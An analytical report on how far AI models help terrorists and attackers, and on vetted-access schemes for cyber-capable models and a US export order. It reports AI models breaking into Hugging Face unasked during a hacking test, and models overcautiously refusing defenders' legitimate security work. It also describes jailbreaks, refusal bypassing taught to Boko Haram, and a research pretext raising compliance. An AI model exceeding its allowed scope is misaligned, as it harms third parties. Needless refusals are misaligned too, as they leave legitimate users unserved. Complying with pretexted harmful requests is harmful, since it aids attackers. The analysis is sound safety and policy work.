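Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) presents a pilot benchmark that tries to measure how much help a terrorist would get from AI models. The organisation, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, has listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, and the pilot covered 26 of them. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no second attempt after a refusal. Some prompts stated a harmful purpose, some did not, and some claimed the user was a researcher. Every request was for something harmful, so a model that complied would be helping an attacker.

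| What the pilot measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Responses that refused fully | 57% |
| Responses that began with a refusal, then gave the content anyway | 15% |
| Responses that gave usable help beyond a web search | About a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be doing research | 42% |
| Refusals of requests about explosives | About 80% |
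| Refusals about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms | About a third |

About a third of chatbot responses might help terrorist groups, although DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reported the figure as a third of chatbots. The difference matters because a model that helps once in ten attempts is still useful to someone who asks ten times.

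The average also depends on which models the organisation chose. Two were open-weight models whose safeguards other people had removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that 32% of all responses were usable. If every model answered the same number of prompts, and every compliant answer from those two was usable, the other 25 models gave usable help about 27% of the time. That rate is still high, but it comes from mostly open-weight models, and the models most people use may behave differently.

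### The comparison with a search engine

The organisation tested the common objection that chatbots don't help terrorists because the information is already online. It used automated web searches to collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much the model's answer added. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, graders also have to check accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer doesn't help an attacker. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about these weapons or explosives that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions.

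This is a good reply to the claim that chatbots only repeat what a search would find. It is less useful to a developer deciding whether to restrict one model, because the best substitute for that model is often another AI model. The pilot estimates how much AI models add to search engines, which is more than any one model adds when the others are available.

It also graded written responses rather than completed acts, and the laboratory trial with novices found no clear gain in their physical work. The finding that a third of responses gave usable help therefore does not show that the same share of would-be attackers would become more dangerous.

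Adam Hadley, the organisation's executive director, calls the figures lower bounds because an ordinary user would keep asking. He is probably right that a persistent user could get more from these models, but a longer conversation also gives a model more evidence about the user. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes a separate test in which Claude refused to say where to buy knives in Dublin after the user had asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the map of a particular school. The question about knives alone would have given it little reason to refuse. Claude withheld practical help in 49 of 72 cases in that test.

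The pilot's ranking of models is less reliable than its averages. Each model received about 90 prompts, or three or four for each kind of misuse. If a model complied with 30% of them, its true rate could plausibly be between 20% and 40%. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, but the test contained no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have come first. Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark addresses this by also scoring how often a model refuses harmless requests.

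Tech Against Terrorism funded its own test, wants developers to treat terrorism as a separate safety category, and offers to help them do so. That gives it an interest in alarming results. Outside researchers could resolve most of the doubt by regrading a sample of the responses.

### Capability and willingness

Hadley separates what a model can do from what it will do, for whom and on what pretext. Capability limits how much a model could contribute to an attack. Through training and filters, developers influence how much of that help the model will give a user.

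Suppose one model can answer 90% of an attacker's questions but refuses 95% of them, while a weaker model can answer 50% and refuses 10%. If refusals fall evenly across the questions, the stronger model answers 4.5% and the weaker one 45%. A threshold based on capability alone would restrict the stronger model first, although the weaker one answers ten times as many questions. Refusal rates can differ even between models with the same weights, as with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Rosalind.

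A model's capability is a more stable basis for a rule than its compliance with harmful requests, which developers can change with an update and which varies with the wording of the request. For a hosted model, it still makes sense to measure both, because the developer controls the safeguards and can close accounts. Other people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so it is prudent to assume that someone will eventually use it for anything it can do. For these models, a capability threshold is close to the right test.

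The rise from 17% to 42% reflects models giving more help to people who claimed a respectable purpose. The models could not check these claims, and a terrorist could make them too. But some of the increase may be appropriate, because real researchers study weapons and attacks, and a model that ignored their explanations would be less useful to them. The pilot treated all these requests as harmful, so it can't show how much of the increase was reasonable. A know-your-customer check could replace the user's claim with evidence, but it would require many more people to identify themselves.

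A group can also choose the model that refuses the fewest requests. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and proposes that the United States and China agree on common limits so that neither country's models become the easy option. If groups do choose models this way, the average refusal rate matters less than the refusal rate of the most permissive model that is capable enough for the job.

### What terrorists have done with AI

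Tech Against Terrorism also tracks incidents, and by July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 public cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. An attacker who consulted a chatbot might have killed as many people without it, so this link doesn't show that AI caused the deaths. The count also includes mass violence by people who may have had no political aim.

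The tracker must also miss some cases, because it relies on public ones, and arrests and prosecutions often come months or years after the conduct. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reported a sharp rise in such use. But as chatbots become more widely used, more attackers will have used one, even if it made no difference to them. A better measure would compare attackers who used AI with similar attackers who did not, but the public cases are probably too few and too varied for that.

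Other trackers make stronger causal claims. In OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry labelled as AI-generated describes AI's role as "pivotal" in attacks that caused deaths. Showing that AI was pivotal would require evidence of what the attackers could have done without a chatbot.

The most detailed account of an organised group's use of AI comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed 27 former members of the two factions of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement, in 57 sessions. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she said she had worked on the case for almost a decade. Her interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they described using AI to identify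 captured weapons, plan attacks, improve explosives and review what had gone wrong.

Both factions set up AI units. In NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI*, a former commander described one with 23 members in a solar-powered room. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and passed their questions to commanders or the unit. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives linked to Islamic State trained selected leaders, including in how to get around refusals. Contacts abroad helped with accounts and paid subscriptions, so sanctions law and account checks did not keep the group out. In the rule for deciding, e was close to one for Boko Haram, at least with the safeguards of that period.

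Interviewees also described practical gains. One said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Juelich told Al Jazeera that fighters could tell a chatbot what materials they had and ask again when something went wrong. This gave them advice that fitted their situation, which a search engine could not do.

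Her study does not measure uplift or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The foreign trainers may have brought military knowledge as well as laptops, and former fighters may not know which of the two improved their bombs. According to tportal's *Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje*, Google said that Gemini's answers were not specific enough to enable real misuse, and Meta said that the research mostly concerned older versions of its models. The interviews are strong evidence that an armed group organised itself around these tools and valued them, but weak evidence about how many more people it killed as a result.

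### Efficiency or transformation

Many terrorism researchers expected AI to help terrorists less. Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, thought that generative AI could help them "optimize some of their existing capabilities", most obviously propaganda. A GNET analysis describes terrorists' adoption of generative AI as slow and piecemeal. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticise a habit of portraying extremists as quick and skilled adopters of new technology. Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expect the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

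History supports the sceptics. President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks in 2009, but by May 2026 nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Attackers instead found new ways to use knives and vehicles. Exaggerated fears also do harm. The fear that terrorists would acquire weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq.

The Nigerian interviews count against the view that adoption is slow and mostly about propaganda. They fit the view that AI makes existing work more efficient, since Boko Haram still fights with guns, bombs and drones. Hadley agrees with most of the sceptics' reasoning but draws a different conclusion. He argues that if terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and hard to detect, an open-weight model without safeguards suits them very well. He adds that small amounts of help and encouragement can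 accumulate over a long conversation with a lone extremist. In the rule's terms, a chatbot might raise both the number of attempts and their chance of success.

Making a group more efficient can also cause many deaths. Suppose an insurgent group attempts 200 attacks a year, each of which kills 20 people if it succeeds. If AI raises the chance of success from 30% to 35%, it adds 200 expected deaths a year. This is half the toll averted by the restriction in the hypothetical starting case, where a success kills 10,000. The difficulty is what a restriction would take from other users, almost all of whom want the abilities involved (reading maps, repairing engines, reviewing a plan). Blocking specific requests and closing the group's accounts would burden other users far less than withholding the model from everyone.

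### What would have changed Aum Shinrikyo's outcome

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and the will to kill, but its efforts to use chemical and biological weapons mostly failed. Its attempts with botulinum toxin and anthrax failed partly because it could not tell dangerous strains from harmless ones and had grown its anthrax from a vaccine strain. It did make sarin, a nerve agent, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Impurities kept that attack from being far deadlier. Al-Qaeda also invested heavily in chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but did not demonstrate a serious ability to use them.

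A model that only answers questions would have helped Aum Shinrikyo with the problems it knew it had. But if the cult's scientists believed a culture was lethal, they had no reason to ask whether it was harmless. To catch that mistake, a model would have had to review their work and point out the error unprompted, which takes judgement as well as knowledge. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former Boko Haram fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy". He was describing conventional weapons, where failures are obvious. The makers of a biological weapon may learn much less from a failure.

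Correcting a single error might not have been enough either. Suppose that a weapon takes four independent steps and a group has a 20% chance of completing each, which gives it a 0.16% chance of completing all four. A model that guarantees success at one step raises the overall chance to 0.8%, while a model that raises the chance at every step to 60% raises it to about 13%. In this invented example, moderate help with every step is much more dangerous than perfect help with one.

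Aum also falls between the novice and expert thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic, because its scientists were not novices and its weapons were not new. A model would meet a threshold for such a group if it could find the mistakes in a trained team's work on a known weapon. Developers could study this safely by planting errors in a harmless substitute project and recording how often teams find them with and without the model. A model might meet this threshold well before it can replace a world-leading specialist, which is what CB-2 requires.

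Aum would still have needed a model that would help it. A hosted model might have refused, or its developer might have noticed months of suspicious questions. But a group with Aum's money could probably have rented or bought the computers to run an open-weight model instead.

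## Cyber-capable models for vetted users only

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for users they had vetted, because the wording of a request often doesn't show who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer or from an intruder who has stolen the code. Anthropic at first picked the users itself, while OpenAI invited people to apply and checked their identities.

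### Partners picked by Anthropic

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

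Anthropic gave the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in free usage. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

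Anthropic therefore chose partners largely by how much they had to protect. Denying these users access would add the most to B, the term in the decision rule for the benefit that a restriction takes away. Well-known companies are also unlikely to be fronts for terrorists, though a hostile state could still recruit one of their employees.

Giving a model to a short list of vetted users can protect many people, because everyone who updates a program benefits when its maker fixes a flaw. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified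 flaws from April to July. This figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic benefits from a large number, so Mozilla's smaller count of flaws it fixed is better evidence.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. These attacks have many steps, so the result suggests that the model can do much more than find single flaws. It is weaker evidence of what the model could do against real networks whose owners watch for intruders and respond.

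### Applicants checked by OpenAI

OpenAI had started its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February, two months before Glasswing. It expected many developers to offer models with strong hacking abilities soon, some with open weights, and wanted defenders to have its best models first. Security teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that, soon after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced plans to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to its cyber tools. Users who completed more verification would get more capabilities, and the top tier would receive GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on vulnerability research. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that no one should be in the business of "picking winners and losers"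 in cybersecurity, which sounded like a criticism of Anthropic's shorter list.

In August OpenAI added two tiers to its Daybreak security programme, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Daybreak Blue serves defenders, and Daybreak Red serves people with permission to attack systems in order to test them. By November, OpenAI said Daybreak included thousands of security professionals.

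The two companies also build their restricted models differently. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. An Anthropic manager told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026) that the company had set Fable's cyber limits conservatively and that they would block some legitimate security work. Fable 5.2, released in November, triggers about 60% fewer cyber blocks than the previous version, but still refuses to do penetration testing or write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

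Because Fable and Mythos use the same model, anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards gets much of what Mythos users have. A report three days after Fable 5's release described a way past them and led to the US order that barred foreigners from both. OpenAI instead gives vetted users a separately trained model. Its latest, GPT-6 Cyber, outperforms the public GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). So someone who gets past Astra's safeguards would have a weaker hacking tool than vetted customers have, though still a dangerous one.

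Safeguards account for most of the difference between public and vetted access in one of Anthropic's tests. The company asked models to rediscover 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and the publicly available Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off, Help Net Security reported. Both models may have seen some of the flaws in training, so the gap between them could be wider for new flaws.

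### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI uses the levels High and Critical for hacking as well as biology. Under its 2025 framework, a model is High for hacking if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026.

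According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), a model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many critical systems that are in actual use and hardened (given extra defences), and can write working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only a general goal.

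Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when a hardened browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary account on a hardened operating system full control of the machine.

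These results support the first condition but don't quite match its wording. The expert assessments covered one browser and one operating system, while the condition refers to many critical systems and to flaws of every severity. OpenAI also doesn't explain how much the experts contributed, which matters because the Critical level is defined by what a model can do without human help. OpenAI may have unpublished results that settle both points. If not, it rated Astra Critical partly as a precaution, much as it had rated ChatGPT agent High for biology.

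OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards that its framework requires for a model rated Critical. On 28 August, four days before it announced the rating, it resumed a large training run for future versions of the model, saying that new security requirements were in place. Outsiders cannot independently verify that the safeguards are adequate.

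OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. They include the US government and companies in the trusted-access scheme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). For everyone else, OpenAI designed safeguards to stop Astra from writing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems and from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

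OpenAI also tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker could still succeed by trying many jailbreaks. If each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Separate classifiers should catch many of these attempts, and a long run of refusals would give OpenAI a reason to close the account.

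Vetting users offers little protection when a model exceeds its instructions. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no hostile user had asked them to. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. When OpenAI later simulated the test with tempting targets nearby, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

### Tiers and application forms

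In October Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's approach. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a single three-tier programme that replaced Glasswing and an older scheme for security professionals. Organisations can now apply instead of waiting for Anthropic to choose them, and individuals can apply for the lowest tier. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with the results of a test reported by Help Net Security, in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 50 simulated attacks under each set of safeguards.

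| Access | Who may apply | Examples of permitted work | Target time for review | Simulated attacks completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | No application | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws | – | 0 |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Studying malware, checking whether flaws are real | Two days | 4 |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks | 34 |
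| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on power grids or flight systems | None set | Not reported |

The safeguards for Defense Access interrupted 46 of the 50 attacks, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, the safeguards interrupted none, so the 16 attacks that failed presumably did so because of the model's limits. Anthropic still blocks some actions at this tier, such as deploying ransomware. But if a hostile group obtained Red Team Access, only Anthropic's monitoring could stop it from using the model for an ordinary break-in. Careful vetting therefore matters much more at this tier than at the one below.

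OpenAI was more selective with GPT-6 Cyber, which it released on 5 November and also rated Critical. Only selected Daybreak Red customers received it at first, with the rest of the tier to follow over the coming weeks, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. By default, API requests must come from approved networks. OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, and that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown.

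The Linux project cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. At that price, the better-funded individual attackers on RAND's scale could afford a few. The results are OpenAI's own, the price may leave out staff time, and an exploit is only one part of a break-in. Even so, the results suggest that an attacker with little money could gain a lot from unrestricted access.

Google restricted its Gemini 4 Argon model more broadly. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google was offering the model first to members of its Fairwind Program. More than 650 organisations, including governments and operators of critical infrastructure, were already taking part in the programme, according to ENTER.CO's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google requires members to limit use to their own security teams. After Fairwind members, it planned to offer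 Argon to paying API customers and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan, but it gave no date when it announced the model on 30 September. It also said Argon would refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks, as BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reported.

Withholding a whole model is simpler than withholding only its hacking abilities, because no classifier is needed to separate hacking requests from other requests. But it also excludes people who have no interest in hacking. Google built Argon for legal and financial work too, so lawyers and accountants have to wait while security teams test it.

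### What applicants must show

OpenAI requires individuals to pass government ID and know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical identity document and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic also looks at the employer's record. A penetration-testing firm can show an industry accreditation or recent credit for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work, such as a client reference. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance.

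Both companies monitor what customers do after approving them. Anthropic normally requires customers to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. It exempts some organisations that already had permission to use its strongest models without data retention, which makes any misuse by them harder to detect.

Some of the rules target account theft, which even perfect vetting of applicants would not prevent. Since 1 September OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential that an attacker cannot steal with a fake login page. Anthropic requires customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Under a seven-day limit, the criminals who used one stolen key for three weeks would have had to steal another or stop.

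These documents are better evidence of an applicant's competence than of its intentions. Organisations vouch for their own security controls and background checks. A hostile state could register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers with genuine clients. This would be slow and might fail, but intelligence services have run front companies for longer than that.

Anthropic publishes the list of documents but not how it weighs them, and it warns that meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval. It reviews every Specialized application "in collaboration with the US government" without explaining the government's role. It may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many applicants it refuses or how many approved users it later removes. Without those numbers,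 outsiders cannot estimate how often either company makes mistakes.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate check will refuse many legitimate applicants if hostile ones are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 people apply, 20 of them are hostile, and the check admits 10% of the hostile applicants and refuses 2% of the rest. It would admit 2 hostile applicants and refuse the other 18, along with about 2,000 legitimate ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people refused would be hostile.

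A stricter check that admitted 5% of hostile applicants and refused 10% of legitimate ones would keep out one more hostile user and about 8,000 more legitimate users. It is worth adopting only if that one hostile user would cause more harm than the 8,000 defenders could prevent. That is probably not true of someone committing ordinary fraud, but it could be true of a group that can shut down a power grid.

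This is a good reason to have tiers. A developer can use a loose check for abilities that do limited harm and a strict one for the most dangerous abilities, which few people need. If only 500 teams apply for the top tier, a check that refuses 10% of legitimate applicants turns away about 50 legitimate teams.

Hostile applicants may also reapply, which Anthropic allows seven days after a rejection. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an applicant who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting in. If all 20 hostile applicants did this, about 13 would get in. A developer that recognises returning applicants can keep the number much lower, but a state can supply new people and new documents.

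When a developer picks partners by invitation, there are no rejected applicants to count, but a hospital that was never invited is as badly off as one whose application was rejected.

### Defenders outside the circle

Restricting access to cyber-capable models can hinder defenders during an attack. Forlini reported that when Hugging Face was under attack, its staff tried to use Anthropic's models against the intruding agents, but the models were too cautious and refused, so the staff used an open Chinese model instead. Defense Access currently aims to review applications in two days, which would be of little use in such an emergency unless the company had applied beforehand.

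Some vetted security researchers also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by The Vanguard USA. If they are right, the limits hold back defenders more than attackers, who already have a substitute.

Anthropic largely accepts that too few users have access. It has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. But in June it said that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had safeguards strong enough to release such abilities to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered sufficient, though these blocked most of the security work that people outside the vetted group wanted the model for.

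The developers also offer help that doesn't require full access. Customers of Anthropic's business plan can have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through Claude Security without joining the verification programme. OpenAI is offering $1 billion in credits to defenders with limited resources, and in August Anthropic created a $35 million credit fund, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported. A scanning product seems a sensible compromise, since a hospital mostly needs a list of its security flaws, not a model that attacks other networks. An attacker could still scan open-source code that other people rely on, so the provider has to monitor this product for misuse too.

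A better reply is that Glasswing's partners protected outsiders by fixing software that everyone uses. The fixes came slowly, though. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers said they had too few people to keep up, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, so the share fixed would have risen later. But giving the model to thousands more organisations would have produced more reports for the same maintainers.

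Organisations that update their software quickly gain from Glasswing whether or not they are members. Those that update slowly may be worse off for a time, since each published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. According to CyberScoop, three security organisations concluded in a joint report that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who find and use flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

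### Governments that had to ask

The companies decided which governments and businesses could use these models. In April OpenAI was discussing access to GPT-5.4-Cyber with US government agencies but was not offering it to them. By June NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos Preview, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). That was about two months after Anthropic's first partners started scanning for flaws in software that European governments also use.

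Anthropic replied that it would work with the US and allied governments to expand Glasswing, and that it intended to reach many more countries. But it expanded the programme with the US government, which now helps review every application for the top tier. A European state that wants to test its own power grid with the least restricted model may therefore need approval from both Anthropic and the US government.

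Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the June order made this dependence obvious. US allies mainly risk delay, since they can usually expect to get access eventually. States that Washington distrusts cannot expect this, though they also have hospitals to protect. Vetting cannot easily help them, because the same government may run both the agency that defends its country's networks and the one that attacks other countries.

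### Who controls the list

Access to these models has become a commercial advantage, and a few developers decide who gets it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and Axios described the developers as kingmakers for the security industry. Anthropic's first partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, while their smaller competitors had to wait. OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini. This gives it a reason to admit paying customers who look doubtful, but also to avoid the scandal that a hostile customer would cause.

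The Stimson Center adds that money and attention spent on restricting access can't be spent on repairing weak systems. It expects open models to catch up soon, though it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. In June, Anthropic also expected others to catch up, with many companies having models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and it presented Glasswing as a way to use that time.

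OpenAI answered the charge of favouritism by verifying people through published steps and admitting as many as possible. That answer became harder to sustain as the models improved. OpenAI first gave access to Astra's advanced functions to a small group that it would not name.

Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over Glasswing's work. So far Anthropic has made the access decisions itself, sharing them with the US government at the top tier. The application process it opened in October reduces the need for lobbying because firms can see which documents they need. But existing Glasswing members moved straight into the Specialized tier and kept the models they already used without new approval, while newcomers have to show why Red Team Access is not enough.

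## The US order that barred foreigners from two models

Anthropic and OpenAI normally decide who may use their models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department overruled Anthropic for 18 days, barring it from giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. The order was the first known use of US export controls on a particular leading AI model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

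The department published little about its reasons. Most of the record consists of Anthropic's statements, letters that reporters obtained, and remarks by unnamed officials and company insiders.

### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the plan several times and met no objection.

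Some officials were already uneasy about who was using Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The firm named in news reports denied any link with China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to the Washington Post.

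On Thursday 11 June, during a call about another matter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. The officials referred Jassy to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who spoke to him the same day. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

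Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

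Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that a source close to Anthropic denied the company had refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic offered to work on the problem but would not take the model down in the meantime.

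Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On Friday 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again on 1 July.

### How export law reaches a hosted model

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. The department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

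Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence use of the models by China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not say what the fear was based on.

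Neither ground settles whether using a hosted model involves an export. Someone in Toronto who uses Fable receives answers, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the answers, and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them has the technology. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only people such as Anthropic's foreign employees. An answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make or use something that export law already covers, such as certain hacking software. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter named the models, not a type of answer or a listed item that the answers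 would help to make.

That leaves access, but in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the underlying code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote use, presumably because members thought it lacked that power.

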